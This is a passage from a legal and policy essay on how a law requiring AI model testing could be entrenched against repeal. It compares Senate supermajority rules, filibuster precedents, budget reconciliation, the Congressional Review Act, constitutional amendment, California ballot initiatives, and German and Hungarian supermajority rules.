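A supermajority rule makes change less frequent. *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse* (Gilbert, 2017) argues that it also makes changes smaller. In the paper's example, the tax rate is 1 per cent and three legislators would like rates of 2, 10 and 20 per cent. By majority vote, they can raise the rate to 10 per cent. If all three must agree, they can raise it only slightly, because the legislator who wants 2 per cent would rather keep 1 per cent than accept 10.

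The same thing could happen to an AI law in the Senate. In a second hypothetical, the law requires developers to test each new model for 10 days before release, and R* requires 67 votes to change it. As models become more capable, every senator decides that 10 days is too short. Thirty-four want 20 days, 33 want 60 and 33 want 90. Given two options, each senator prefers the one closer to their own figure.

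Under majority rule the Senate would settle on 60 days, since 66 senators prefer it to anything shorter and 67 prefer it to anything longer. Under R*, the 34 most reluctant senators can block any bill. They will accept more than 10 days but not more than 30, because 30 is as far from their preferred 20 as the existing law is. Now suppose that every senator's preferred figure rises by 10 days a year, and each bill goes as far as the reluctant 34 would like:

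| Year | What the three groups want | Result under majority rule | Result under R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 60 and 90 days | 60 days | 20 days |
| 2 | 30, 70 and 100 days | 70 days | 30 days |
| 3 | 40, 80 and 110 days | 80 days | 40 days |

The Senate amends the entrenched law every year, but the law is always at least 40 days short of what 66 senators want. Gilbert calls this entrenchment failure because the law is neither stable nor responsive.

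Changing a law in small steps is also expensive if much of the cost of each change is fixed. Gilbert points out that when a sales tax rises, shops have to reprogram every cash register, which takes the same effort for a small increase as for a large one. If each new testing period cost developers $50 million in revised procedures, going from 10 days to 60 would cost $50 million in one bill but $250 million in five steps of 10 days. A badly outdated law with high fixed costs needs one large change, and entrenchment tends to prevent it. Where costs grow with the size of the change, small steps waste less, and Gilbert finds the case for entrenchment stronger.

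How serious this failure is for AI depends on how opinion changes, because it happens when views keep moving gradually in one direction. But a major accident might suddenly persuade the reluctant 34 to want 80 days, and the Senate could then make a large change even under R*. If views swing back and forth as parties win and lose elections, an entrenched law may not change at all. Cooter and Gilbert suggest that this is why constitutions often entrench election procedures and the division of power between branches.

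Technical rules for AI are likely to follow the first pattern, because the systems they cover keep becoming more capable. A testing period, a list of dangerous abilities or a definition of "model" may soon need more than a small adjustment. Support for having a regulator at all may follow the electoral pattern. The drafter therefore has a reason to entrench the regulator's power to block a release while leaving the tests to ordinary law or to the regulator. P mostly does this already, since it prohibits whatever the regulator has found unacceptably dangerous without specifying how the regulator must decide.

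R* is more of a problem because it covers every amendment to P, including one that would make P stricter. A drafter could limit it to amendments that *weaken* P, but it is often unclear whether a change does so. For example, replacing a long general test with a shorter one aimed at particular dangers might weaken oversight or improve it. A one-way clause would also make a rule that is too strict harder to correct than one that is too lax.

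### Which premises hold

Posner and Vermeule are right that no clause of the Constitution expressly forbids entrenchment, but that doesn't settle which of two equal Congresses should prevail. In *Newton*, the Court gave a practical reason to choose the later one, which is that it knows the present circumstances. Current voters can also remove its members if they dislike the result. These are policy reasons that the text doesn't require judges to adopt, and a country could reasonably choose a different rule. But American judges have already chosen to favor the later legislature, and Posner and Vermeule do not show that this choice was wrong.

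The comparison with the gravel path fails because a majority that wants smooth paths can vote the money for concrete by itself, whereas one facing R* needs the consent of members who want the ban to stay. Ordinary laws can also be hard to remove, and Levinson and Sachs cite Social Security as a programme that has resisted change without any legal barrier. Some physical changes are even harder to undo than an entrenched law. These examples show that present decisions always burden the future, but not that today's legislature should be able to give a minority a veto.

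The claim that commitment is valuable is the strongest of the three, within limits. Doran contrasts government debt, where lenders reward a firm promise, with national security, where governments need to adapt as conditions change. AI oversight resembles both. Developers and the public would benefit from knowing that a regulator will still exist in ten years, but not from a guarantee that it will still use today's tests.

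It therefore does not follow that legislatures should be free to entrench whatever they like. The case is stronger for a narrow clause that passes with a two-thirds vote and protects only the regulator's basic powers. Even that clause would not bind Congress under current law, so anyone who wanted its benefits would have to get them through something other than an ordinary statute.

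## Supermajority rules and other hurdles inside the legislature

The Senate already has a rule much like R*, though it isn't in a statute. Most bills need support from 60 of the 100 senators before the chamber can vote on passing them, and the Senate's own rules make that threshold harder to change than an ordinary law. A bill repealing the example statute would face the same threshold even if the statute had no repeal clause.

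### Rules V and XXII

Senators may debate a bill for as long as they like unless the Senate votes to stop them, which is called cloture. Prolonging debate to keep a bill from a final vote is called a filibuster. Under Rule XXII, cloture takes three-fifths of all sitting senators, so 41 can block a bill that the other 59 support. They no longer have to hold the floor to do this. A senator today can simply object, as Mesa (2026) explains in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*.

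Cloture on a proposal to change the Senate's standing rules has a higher threshold of two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if everyone votes. Under Rule V in the Senate Manual, the rules "shall continue from one Congress to the next" unless senators change them in the way the rules provide. The Senate added this provision in 1959, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"First Day" Proceedings and Procedural Change in the Senate*.

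The 60-vote threshold corresponds to P in the example statute, and the two-thirds requirement to R. The House adopts its rules by majority vote every two years, but Rule V stops a new Senate from doing the same. Posner and Vermeule call the combination a classic entrenchment.

The Senate can change its rules by a simple majority once debate has ended, as it did in 1982 when it repealed its limits on outside earnings by 54 votes to 38. Reaching that vote is harder. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Considering Changes in Senate Rules* points out that opponents can filibuster twice, first on whether to take up the proposal and then on the proposal itself.

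Rappaport and McGinnis rely on this distinction. They think a legislature may adopt supermajority rules only if a majority can still change them. Point of Order explains that they accept the Senate's rule because the final vote on changing it needs only a majority. In their view, a majority is not entitled to a vote on everything it wants. But this leaves 60 senators who want a new rule with no way to vote on it.

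According to the Congressional Research Service (2016), reformers have argued that the constitutional clause letting each house determine its own rules allows a newly elected Senate to change its rules by simple majority, whatever Rule V provides. A federal judge dismissed a challenge to the filibuster by the campaign group Common Cause, finding no workable standard for reviewing the Senate's rules on debate. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* adds that the cases against entrenched statutes have never covered a legislature's internal rules. Judges would therefore be unlikely either to strike down the 60-vote threshold or to defend it against a Senate majority.

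### How a simple majority sets the threshold aside

Posner and Vermeule wrote in 2002 that later Senates had obeyed the entrenched rule, and they read a confrontation in 1975 as confirming that a simple majority could not close debate. Doran noted in 2018 that the Senate had briefly upheld the opposite ruling during that confrontation. By then the matter had been settled, because Democrats had ended the 60-vote threshold for most nominations in 2013 and Republicans had done the same for Supreme Court nominations in 2017.

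Neither party amended Rule XXII. They created a precedent, meaning a decision by the Senate on how to apply its rules. In September 2025 Republicans used the same method to let the Senate confirm nominees in groups, and the Congressional Research Service's *Consideration of Nominations En Bloc* (2025) sets out what happened:

1. The majority leader, John Thune, proposed a resolution allowing the Senate to consider 48 nominees together. The vote to end debate on it was 52 to 47, short of 60.
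2. The Senate agreed, by 52 to 45, to reconsider that vote. Senators usually can filibuster an appeal against a ruling, but not at this stage.
3. Thune asserted that cloture on such a resolution needed only a simple majority.
4. The presiding officer ruled against him, because the 2013 precedent covered only single nominations.
5. Thune appealed to the full Senate, which overturned the ruling by 53 votes to 45.
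6. The Senate voted on cloture again. The result was 53 to 43, and this time it was enough.

Six days later the Senate began the same steps for the vote on the nominees themselves. The majority left the words "three-fifths" in the rule but voted that they did not apply, which resembles Posner and Vermeule's example of redefining "bicycle".

The change covers most executive posts outside the cabinet, so it would probably cover the head of an AI regulator. A president and 51 senators could install officials who never find any model dangerous, so P would prohibit nothing.

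### The threshold at the end of 2026

The Senate's 60-vote threshold for legislation has survived a year of attacks from President Trump, who wanted Senate Republicans to abolish it and pass a voter-identification bill. Majority Leader John Thune repeatedly said he lacked the votes to abolish it. According to Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026), Senator Kevin Cramer said that 25 or 30 Republican colleagues opposed abolition without admitting it publicly. The main argument for keeping the rule, made by Senator John Curtis, is that the next majority would undo the work of any party that ended it.

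Democrats then won the November midterm elections. *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (Greene, 2026) reports that they will hold 56 seats from January. They will therefore need four Republican votes to end debate on most bills. On 1 December they re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to abolish the filibuster. Schumer has not committed to keeping or abolishing it. Mesa thinks a decision is unlikely before the 2028 election, because Trump can veto Democratic bills until January 2029.

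A more modest proposal from the Democrat Jeff Merkley and the Republican Steve Daines would keep the 60-vote threshold but let bipartisan bills pass by simple majority. Its sponsors need 67 votes to adopt it. The effect on the example statute would depend largely on how the rule defined "bipartisan", since a repeal bill with a little support from each party might qualify.

The threshold seems to last, like New Zealand's protected electoral provisions, because members of both parties expect to be in the minority again. But both parties have made exceptions when they wanted something badly enough.

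### Procedures written into statutes

The drafters of the AI law might try to create a similar hurdle in the statute itself with a clause, H, that reads, "Neither house may consider a bill that weakens P unless two-thirds of its members agree." Unlike R*, clause H regulates debate and contains no provision voiding a repeal passed by 51 per cent.

Congress writes some of its own procedures into statutes. The Congressional Research Service's *Eight Mechanisms to Enact Procedural Change in the U.S. Senate* (2020) cites the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which created a quick way to overturn agency rules. But the Act also recognises "the constitutional right of either House to change the rules" at any time. Posner and Vermeule knew of no statute of this kind without a similar clause.

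They suggest two reasons for the proviso. Without it, the House would need the Senate's agreement to change how it conducts its own debates, although the Constitution gives each house that power separately. The president would also gain a say, because changing the procedure would take a new statute, which the president could veto. On Doran's view of the Constitution, the proviso makes little practical difference, since each house could disregard the procedure anyway.

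Clause H would therefore be easier to remove than to enact. Its supporters would need 60 senators to enact it, but a majority of the House could later set it aside for a particular bill, and 51 senators could do so by precedent.

### Deficit targets, spending caps and a Medicare board

Congress has tried several times to constrain its successors' spending. The Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985, usually called Gramm-Rudman, set deficit targets that were supposed to fall to zero in 1991. If Congress missed a target, automatic spending cuts would follow. The legal scholar Paul Kahn objected that the law burdened later Congresses, because a majority willing to spend more might not be willing to vote openly to override the targets.

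Posner and Vermeule call Gramm-Rudman "pseudo-entrenchment." Later legislators must act to change any statute, and a simple majority could change this one. Congress did so repeatedly. In 1987 it postponed the deadline for a balanced budget to 1993, and in 1990 it replaced the law's approach with limits on spending and a requirement to pay for new tax cuts and benefits. The deficit in 1991 was about $269 billion.

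The Budget Control Act of 2011 also used automatic cuts, this time to enforce spending caps. The cuts took effect in March 2013, so the Act had some force, but Congress relaxed the caps in 2013, 2015 and 2018. Doran observes that both the 1985 and 2011 laws came out of long negotiations between the parties, but that did not give later Congresses a reason to accept the results.

The Independent Payment Advisory Board came closer to R*. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created it to propose savings in Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, whenever costs grew too fast. The health secretary had to carry out its proposals unless Congress passed equivalent savings. The Act set out a special resolution for ending this process. Members had to introduce it by 1 February 2017, and Congress had to enact it by 15 August 2017 with the votes of three-fifths of the members of each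 house. Another clause barred both houses from considering bills that would change the board's procedure or the clause itself.

Congress missed the deadline, but in February 2018 it abolished the board in an ordinary law, the same one that relaxed the spending caps. The Senate passed that law by 71 votes to 28 and the House by 240 to 186. The repeal took effect even though it came too late to meet the 2010 conditions and fell short of the 261 House votes they required, three-fifths of the full membership.

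This is good evidence that Congress does not treat such clauses as binding, but it is a poor test of how much they deter. The board had few defenders, and no president had ever appointed a member. A separate repeal bill had won 307 votes in the House a few months earlier, so the board's opponents might well have met the three-fifths requirement if they had needed to.

Some commitments have held better. An 1871 law ended treaty-making with Native American tribes, and every later Congress has honoured it. The military base closures of the 1990s also went ahead, as three successive Congresses followed the procedure set by a 1990 law. A commission's list of closures took effect after the president approved it, unless Congress rejected it within 45 days. Members therefore did not have to vote for the closures. P has a similar advantage, since a finding takes effect without a vote in Congress,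 but an individual finding would also give a powerful developer a clear reason to lobby for an exception.

### Counting the votes for repeal

Although these clauses failed, the ordinary process for passing laws protects every federal statute. To repeal the AI law, its opponents would normally have to complete these steps:

1. **House committee.** A committee approves the repeal bill. Its chair can prevent this by leaving the bill off the agenda.
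2. **House floor.** The Rules Committee proposes terms for the debate, and the House approves those terms and then the bill. Each vote takes 218 members if all 435 take part.
3. **Senate debate.** After a Senate committee has considered the bill, 60 senators vote to end debate on taking it up, and 60 vote to end debate on the bill itself.
4. **Senate passage.** The bill passes with 51 votes.
5. **A single text.** The two houses settle any differences between their versions, which gives opponents further chances to block the bill.
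6. **The president.** The president signs it. After a veto, 290 representatives and 67 senators must vote to override.

R* would have let 34 senators block repeal. The cloture rule lets 41 do so, which gives the AI law much of the same protection without any special wording. The cloture rule is also close to symmetric entrenchment, because passing the law takes the same 60 votes as repealing it.

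However, the same protection would apply to a law forbidding AI regulation, and it can also keep new laws from passing. By the count Doran cites, southern senators used filibusters between 1922 and 1965 to block ten civil rights measures and force major compromises on five others. A minority of 41 senators who oppose AI oversight could stop the example statute from passing.

### Reconciliation and the Byrd rule

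Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass some bills without meeting the 60-vote threshold. Both houses first adopt a budget resolution instructing committees to change taxes or spending by stated amounts. Congress then combines the committees' proposals in one bill. The Senate may debate the bill for only 20 hours, so its supporters need no cloture vote and can pass it with 51 votes, or with 50 and the vice president's tie-breaking vote.

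The Byrd rule keeps budget reconciliation from replacing ordinary legislation. A senator can object to any provision that has no effect on federal spending or revenue, or whose budgetary effect is "merely incidental" to its other effects. Keeping the provision then takes 60 votes. If its supporters lose, the provision comes out and the rest of the bill continues. The parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on whether an objection is sound.

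In 2025 an attempt to abolish a regulator failed at this stage. Congress had created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the collapse of Enron, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. House Republicans included a provision in their main budget bill to abolish the board, move its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission and end the fees that fund it. The House passed the bill by a single vote. In June the Senate parliamentarian advised that the provision broke the Byrd rule. Republicans had 53 seats, seven short of the 60 votes needed to waive the rule, and they dropped the provision.

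Ending the board's fees and spending would have changed the federal budget, but the provision's main effect would have been to change who supervises auditors, so the "merely incidental" test probably explains the advice. The final Act lowered the ceiling on the consumer finance bureau's funding, which is more plainly a budgetary change.

A reconciliation bill can still disable a legal duty by removing the penalty for breaking it. In 2017 Republicans used reconciliation to cut the tax penalty for having no health insurance to zero. The requirement to have insurance stayed in the statute, but nobody had to pay for ignoring it. Opponents of the AI law could try to eliminate the fine for releasing a prohibited model in the same way. Their case under the Byrd rule would be weaker, because official forecasters expected the insurance change to reduce deficits by more than $300 billion over ten years,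 while fines on a few developers might raise almost nothing.

The Byrd rule also depends on senators' willingness to follow the parliamentarian's advice. Reynolds notes in *The Senate's Recent Actions on the Congressional Review Act* that the Senate had already avoided consulting the parliamentarian on one question during the 2025 budget process.

### What each route could reach

| Route | Votes needed | Parts of the AI law within reach |
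|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill | House majority, 60 senators, president | All of it |
| Reconciliation | House majority, 51 senators, president | Fees, funding and perhaps fines; probably not P or the regulator's existence |
| Congressional Review Act | House majority, 51 senators, president | The regulator's rules and possibly its findings |
| Appointments | President and 51 senators | Who runs the regulator |
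| New Senate precedent | 51 senators | Nothing directly, but later repeal bills would need only 51 senators |

In May 2025 the Senate made the Congressional Review Act more useful to opponents of regulation. The Act lets Congress overturn an agency's rule, within a limited period after the agency reports it, through a resolution that senators cannot filibuster. Republicans wanted to use it against federal decisions that let California set its own car-emission standards. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had concluded that such a decision was not a rule under the Act. In February 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency, under new leadership, submitted three such decisions to Congress as rules. When three senators asked about them, the audit office replied that its 2023 reasoning still applied. The parliamentarian also advised that the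 decisions did not qualify for the procedure that avoids a filibuster. The Senate decided, in two votes of 51 to 46, that the agency's submission was enough to qualify them. Reynolds describes the Senate as on "a slow march to majority rule".

The same method might work against a single finding under P. The Act excludes decisions that concern only one company or product, so a finding about one model should not count as a rule. But a new head of the AI regulator could submit it to Congress as one, even years later, since one of the California decisions dated from 2023. Congress could then overturn it with 51 votes in the Senate. The Act also forbids an agency to reissue an overturned rule in "substantially the same" form, though no court has tested that ban. The new head could withdraw the finding without Congress, but a vote in Congress might stop the next head from restoring it.

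If a fine is the only penalty for breaking P, a budget bill passed through reconciliation could cut the fine to zero and leave developers free to ignore P. A drafter can guard against this by also letting the regulator ask a court to stop a release. P would then still be enforceable without the fine, and removing the court's power would be much harder to present as a budgetary change.

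## Constitutional provisions and laws passed by voters

A constitution can give the AI law hard entrenchment because it ranks above statutes, so the last-in-time rule does not apply. If P were in the US Constitution, courts would refuse to apply a later Act of Congress permitting the release of dangerous models, however large its majority and however clear its wording. The difficulty is getting P into the Constitution.

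### Article V

Article V of the Constitution requires two steps for an amendment. Two-thirds of each house of Congress must first propose it. (Two-thirds of the state legislatures can instead demand a convention to propose one, but they have never done so.) Three-quarters of the states, or 38 of the 50, must then ratify it.

Thirteen states can block any amendment to the US Constitution. Every state except Nebraska has a two-chamber legislature, and ratification by a legislature normally needs both chambers, so opponents need to win only one chamber in each of the thirteen. At the 2020 census, the thirteen least populous states held about 4 per cent of the country's people.

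The Constitution was last amended in 1992, when the states completed ratification of the Twenty-seventh Amendment, which delays changes to congressional pay until after the next House election. Congress had proposed it in 1789. The most recent amendment ratified without such a delay lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971. The following year Congress proposed the Equal Rights Amendment by very large majorities, but only 35 of the required 38 states had ratified it when the original deadline passed in 1979.

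An AI amendment that did pass would be symmetrically entrenched, in Rappaport and McGinnis's sense, because repealing it would take the same votes as adopting it. Its supporters would hardly need this protection while 38 states still backed the amendment, but they would need it if that support shrank to a minority a decade or two later.

The United States has banned a product in its Constitution once. The Eighteenth Amendment, ratified in 1919, prohibited the manufacture, sale and transport of "intoxicating liquors". It gave Congress and the states power to enforce the ban, but it did not define "intoxicating" or require anyone to pay for enforcement. Congress set the limit at 0.5 per cent alcohol. New York repealed its enforcement law in 1923. In March 1933, Congress raised the limit for beer to 3.2 per cent by ordinary statute, and brewers were selling beer again in April, eight months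 before the Twenty-first Amendment ended Prohibition.

Congress had redefined "intoxicating", much as the park authorities in Posner and Vermeule's example redefined "bicycle". The amendment was still a real obstacle, because the ban on whisky held until the states agreed to lift it. But a constitutional version of P would leave words such as "model" and "dangerous" open to redefinition unless the amendment defined them, and a definition written in 2027 would soon be out of date.

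### Constitutions that change often

Most constitutions are easier to change than the U.S. Constitution. Versteeg and Zackin (2016) found in *Constitutions Unentrenched* that most democratic countries and states revise their constitutions often, which makes those constitutions poor at entrenching their contents. Californians, for example, have amended theirs more than 500 times since 1879.

Versteeg and Zackin think that the people who wrote flexible constitutions distrusted the judges and officials who would interpret and carry them out. The drafters tried to limit those officials' discretion by writing very specific instructions, which they updated as circumstances changed. Versteeg and Zackin found this motive in each of the regions and periods in which constitution-makers moved away from rigid texts. Constitutional theorists, by contrast, usually assume that a constitution exists largely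 to protect broad principles from later change.

This suggests a different way to protect AI oversight, which is to put it in a constitution that voters can easily amend. Suppose that a state constitution requires a regulator to test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers learn to build dangerous models that fall below the threshold, and the regulator, under new leadership, declines to test them. A rigid constitution would leave this gap in place for years, but under a flexible one voters could lower the threshold at the next election, whatever the regulator or the legislature wanted. They could also abolish the regulator just as quickly, so a flexible constitution protects oversight from officials but not from a public that has changed its mind.

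### Laws passed by voters

About half the American states let citizens propose laws by petition and vote on them. A law passed this way is called an initiative statute. In California, only the voters can amend or repeal an initiative statute, unless the statute itself allows the legislature to do so. The rule in *In re Collie* does not prevent this, because it restrains only the legislature. *Binding a Future Legislature* (Micheli, 2023) explains that the state's courts treat the initiative as a power that the people kept for themselves.

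A two-thirds clause therefore has the opposite effect in California. In the example statute, R is meant to take away a power that later majorities would otherwise have. For initiative statutes, the state constitution has already removed that power, and a two-thirds clause restores part of it. *Special Vote Thresholds for Amending Voter-Approved Ballot Measures* (Micheli, 2026) reports that drafters choose two-thirds most often, usually on condition that the amendment furthers the measure's purposes. Some choose a much higher threshold. Proposition 22, the 2020 measure on the employment status of ride-share drivers, which Uber and other companies funded, requires seven-eighths of each house, or 70 of 80 Assembly members and 35 of 40 senators.

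California courts enforce the conditions that voters place on amending their laws. In 1988, voters passed a law regulating insurance rates that allowed the legislature to amend it by a two-thirds vote, but only to further the law's purposes. The legislature later exempted one type of insurance, and in 1995 the state Supreme Court struck down the exemption because it did not further those purposes.

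A hostile majority can still pass a repeal that takes effect only if voters approve it. This requires a simple majority in each house, the governor's signature, and a simple majority at the polls. The protection is therefore one extra vote by the public, which could be a serious obstacle to a repeal that lobbyists want and few voters have heard of.

Passing such a law is hard. Klaus, Singer and Baldassare (2025), in *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy*, count 2,152 proposals since the process began in 1911. Only 19 per cent collected enough signatures to reach the ballot, and voters approved 35 per cent of those, so about one proposal in fifteen became law. For the 2026 election, a statute needed 546,651 valid signatures. Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence* gives an average cost of $15.08 per required signature in 2024.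 At that rate, qualifying for the 2026 ballot would cost about $8 million, before any spending on the campaign itself.

Sponsors could have proposed an amendment to the state constitution instead by collecting another 328,000 signatures, which would have cost roughly $5 million at that price. An amendment also passes with a bare majority of voters. It is only modestly harder to repeal than an initiative statute. The legislature cannot repeal either without the voters' approval, but it needs a two-thirds vote in each house to put an amendment's repeal on the ballot.

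### The AI measures of 2025 and 2026

The five AI initiatives filed in California in late 2025 all proposed statutes. Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group, and OpenAI each filed one on children and chatbots, and each initiative contained a clause cancelling the other if it won more votes. In January 2026 the two organisations jointly backed a single text, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), filed by the law firm Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk. Alexander Oldham, a resident of the San Francisco Bay Area, filed two more, one of which would have created an AI safety commission. A campaign group and the mother of a former OpenAI employee filed the fifth, which would have set up a board to oversee research charities that turn into companies.

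| Measure | How the legislature could amend it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media's first version | Simple majority and the governor | Gave way to the joint measure |
| OpenAI's first version | Two-thirds of each house and the governor | Gave way to the joint measure |
| Joint measure | Two-thirds of each house and the governor, only to further its purposes | Dropped by 12 February 2026 |
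| AI safety commission | Two-thirds of each house to further its purposes; voters must approve any weakening | Withdrawn on 26 February 2026 |

Of the measures offered to voters, the commission measure is the closest to the example statute. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026), an official cost estimate, its seven appointed members would have registered the largest AI companies and reviewed their safety plans. They could have delayed some increases in the capabilities of a company's systems and issued emergency orders to prevent a catastrophe. Fines could have reached 20 per cent of a company's revenue from California.

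The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026) addressed two problems that R* does not. It required the commission to decide which systems were capable enough to regulate and to review that decision at least once a year, so the technical content could change without any vote. It also listed what counted as weakening: narrowing the Act's coverage, weakening enforcement, reducing the commission's authority or limiting what companies must do to reduce harm. A judge could apply that list more easily than the single word "weaken".

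Strengthening the Act would have been difficult too, because it would have required the votes of 54 Assembly members and 27 senators. Fourteen senators could have stopped the legislature from giving the commission a power it turned out to need.

The same clause looks worse in a law that industry helped to write. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports objections from two technology advocacy groups that the joint measure would shield companies from accountability. If the groups were right, the two-thirds requirement would have made it harder for the legislature to replace weak rules with stricter ones. The sponsors could reply that it would also have made the rules harder to repeal.

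OpenAI had dropped the joint measure by 12 February, when Encode AI and Fairplay (2026), two advocacy groups opposed to it, welcomed the decision. The commission measure was withdrawn two weeks later, three weeks after the state had cleared it to collect signatures, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*. In Colorado, the sponsors of another measure withdrew it before its first official hearing (Colorado General Assembly, *2025-2026 #370 AI Regulation*).

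Sponsors can withdraw a ballot measure and still get a law passed. About a decade ago, California began to let them withdraw a measure that had already qualified for the ballot, so they can offer to do so in exchange for a bill in the legislature. This saves them the cost of a campaign, but the resulting law is an ordinary statute, without the protection from repeal by the next legislature that it would have had if voters had passed it.

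### Federal law prevails over both

The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state constitutions as well as state statutes. Congress could therefore displace a California AI law through ordinary legislation, even if every voter in the state had approved that law. Oldham's measure tried to limit this risk by declaring that federal law would override the Act only if Congress expressly said it intended this or made it impossible to comply with both.

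That sentence could not bind a federal court, because federal courts decide preemption by looking at what Congress intended. It might help to show that the state meant its rules to work alongside federal ones, but a state measure cannot take a power from Congress. Passing a law by initiative therefore gives it real protection from the California legislature but none from Congress, where members have already proposed to preempt state AI laws, as a later section explains.

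### Germany's debt brake and its constitutional court

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, is easier to amend than the American one. An amendment needs two-thirds of the Bundestag, the elected chamber, and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, where the state governments sit. In 2009 both chambers used this procedure to entrench a "debt brake", which limited the federal government's structural deficit (its deficit adjusted for the state of the economy) to 0.35 per cent of national output, except in emergencies.

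Germany's constitutional debt brake constrained the government in practice. In November 2023, the Federal Constitutional Court stopped the government from moving €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund. A year later, a dispute over whether to suspend the brake helped bring down the governing coalition.

Germany's parliament loosened the debt brake in March 2025. It exempted defence and security spending above 1 per cent of national output, let the states borrow a little, and set up a €500 billion infrastructure fund outside the limit. In the election of 23 February, the AfD and the Left had together won more than a third of the seats in the next Bundestag, enough to block an amendment if both voted against it. The centre parties therefore recalled the old Bundestag, which approved the change on 18 March with 512 votes, 23 more than needed. The new members took their seats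 a week later.

The brake lasted almost sixteen years in its original form. It stopped a government with an ordinary majority, and the main parties amended it when they agreed that the country had to rearm. The outgoing legislature used its last days to remove a restriction that its successor might have been unable to remove, whereas the usual worry is that an outgoing legislature will bind its successor.

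Three months earlier, in December 2024, the same Bundestag had voted 600 to 69 to entrench the main features of the Constitutional Court in the Basic Law. These include the court's two panels of eight judges, the single twelve-year term, the retirement age and the binding force of its decisions. The Basic Law already provided for the court, but an ordinary statute had fixed the number of judges and the length of their terms, so a bare majority could have packed the court as the National Party packed South Africa's Senate.

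Members left the two-thirds vote for choosing judges in the ordinary statute. Entrenching it would have kept a later majority from appointing only its own supporters, but would also have let a hostile third of the members leave seats empty permanently. The amendment addresses the risk of empty seats separately, by allowing a statute that lets one chamber fill a seat if the other fails to elect a judge in time.

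### Hungary's cardinal laws

Hungary went much further than Germany in protecting ordinary policy. Its 2011 constitution, which Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party adopted alone, required "cardinal laws" on a long list of subjects. Parliament can pass or change a cardinal law only by a two-thirds vote of the members present. *Orbán Wanted to Tie the Hands of the Next Ten Governments* (Molnár 2026, in Hungarian) reports that Fidesz passed several hundred such laws. The Polish research centre OSW (2026) describes them as one of the party's main tools for protecting its legacy.

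They did not survive Fidesz's first defeat. On 12 April 2026 the opposition Tisza party, led by Péter Magyar, won 70 per cent of the seats with 54 per cent of the vote. *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* (Sadurski 2026) points out that Fidesz had won almost exactly the same shares in 2022. Hungary's electoral system gives the winner a large bonus in seats, so a party needs little more than a good election result to meet a two-thirds rule.

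Tisza had enough votes to change cardinal laws one at a time, but it chose to reduce the number of subjects that require them. The seventeenth amendment to the constitution, which took effect on 19 July, lets a simple majority regulate pensions, freedom of information and some of the work of the central bank and the audit office, according to CMS's *Hungary’s parliament passes amendment of the constitution*. In its official reasons, quoted by Molnár, the government argued that the two-thirds rules restricted democratic majorities more widely than necessary. It proposed to keep the rules only for subjects essential to a stable constitutional democracy, such as voting rights and the Constitutional Court.

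This is close to the view of the New Zealand committee that wanted to reserve entrenchment for constitutional matters. It is also unusual for a party to give up many of the two-thirds rules it could have used to protect its own policies. Tisza also plans a more proportional voting system in which one party would seldom win two-thirds of the seats, according to HNonline's *Maďarsku hrozí ústavný chaos. Tisza už chystá reformu, ktorá zmení politické pravidlá* (2026). If that happens, whatever remains on the list will become much harder to change.

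The amendment still relied on entrenchment in part. It gave constitutional rank to a new office that recovers stolen public money, and the office's leaders need a two-thirds vote to take up their six-year terms. CMS, a law firm, advises businesses, correctly as a matter of law, that only another constitutional amendment can now alter the office's existence or core mandate. But the same amendment ended other arrangements that the constitution had protected. It removed the president of the republic at once, abolished the Fiscal Council's veto over the budget, and restored a retirement age that ended the terms of four of the fifteen constitutional judges.

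Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026), in *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, accept that some removals were justified but criticise how the amendment passed, with five days for public comment. They call the cut in the number of subjects that require a two-thirds majority controversial, and think it could have waited for the new constitution that Tisza has promised. The government says that constitution will follow broad consultation and a referendum.

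Hungary is a fair test of entrenchment by a single party, but a weaker test of the two-thirds rule itself. If Tisza had won 60 per cent of the seats, it would have had to govern under Fidesz's rules on pensions and the central bank for at least four years.

### Why officials obey

All these examples depend on a majority obeying the text when it lacks the votes to amend it, but the majority might ignore the text instead. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, asks why powerful people ever put up with constitutional rules that stand in their way. He asks, for example, why a popular president would accept limits on a war that most of the country thinks necessary for its survival.

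Lawyers usually answer that the courts will enforce constitutional limits. Levinson replies that this doesn't explain why presidents obey the courts, since judges command no soldiers. Any system of constitutional law must therefore in some sense enforce itself.

Levinson begins with James Madison, who feared that written lists of rights would be "parchment barriers" against a determined majority. Madison preferred to give power to people who would have their own reasons to defend what the constitution was meant to protect. Levinson shows that this works only if those people's interests match the constitution's aims and the arrangements that give them power are stable. Madison never explained why either condition would hold, or why a rule about who decides should be safer than a rule about what they decide.

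Levinson proposes that political mechanisms can make institutions and procedures last, but seldom work as well for particular policies. One reason may be that each party expects to need the same procedures again, as with New Zealand's electoral rules and the Senate's 60-vote threshold.

The Hungarian case limits this argument, since Tisza removed officials and vetoes as readily as it removed protections for policies. Fidesz alone had filled those offices, and its opponents had little reason to expect any benefit from them. Procedures seem to last when each side expects to use them, and putting them in a constitution does not create that expectation.

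### The rule, the regulator or a duty to legislate

A constitution could protect AI oversight in at least three ways.

| What it protects | Possible text | What a hostile majority could still do |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | No developer may release an AI model that the regulator has found unacceptably dangerous. | Abolish the regulator, or let it make no findings |
| The regulator | There shall be an AI commission of seven members, with power to test models and forbid their release. | Cut its budget, leave seats empty or appoint members who oppose its work |
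| A duty to legislate | Congress shall provide by law for the testing of advanced AI models. | Pass a token law |

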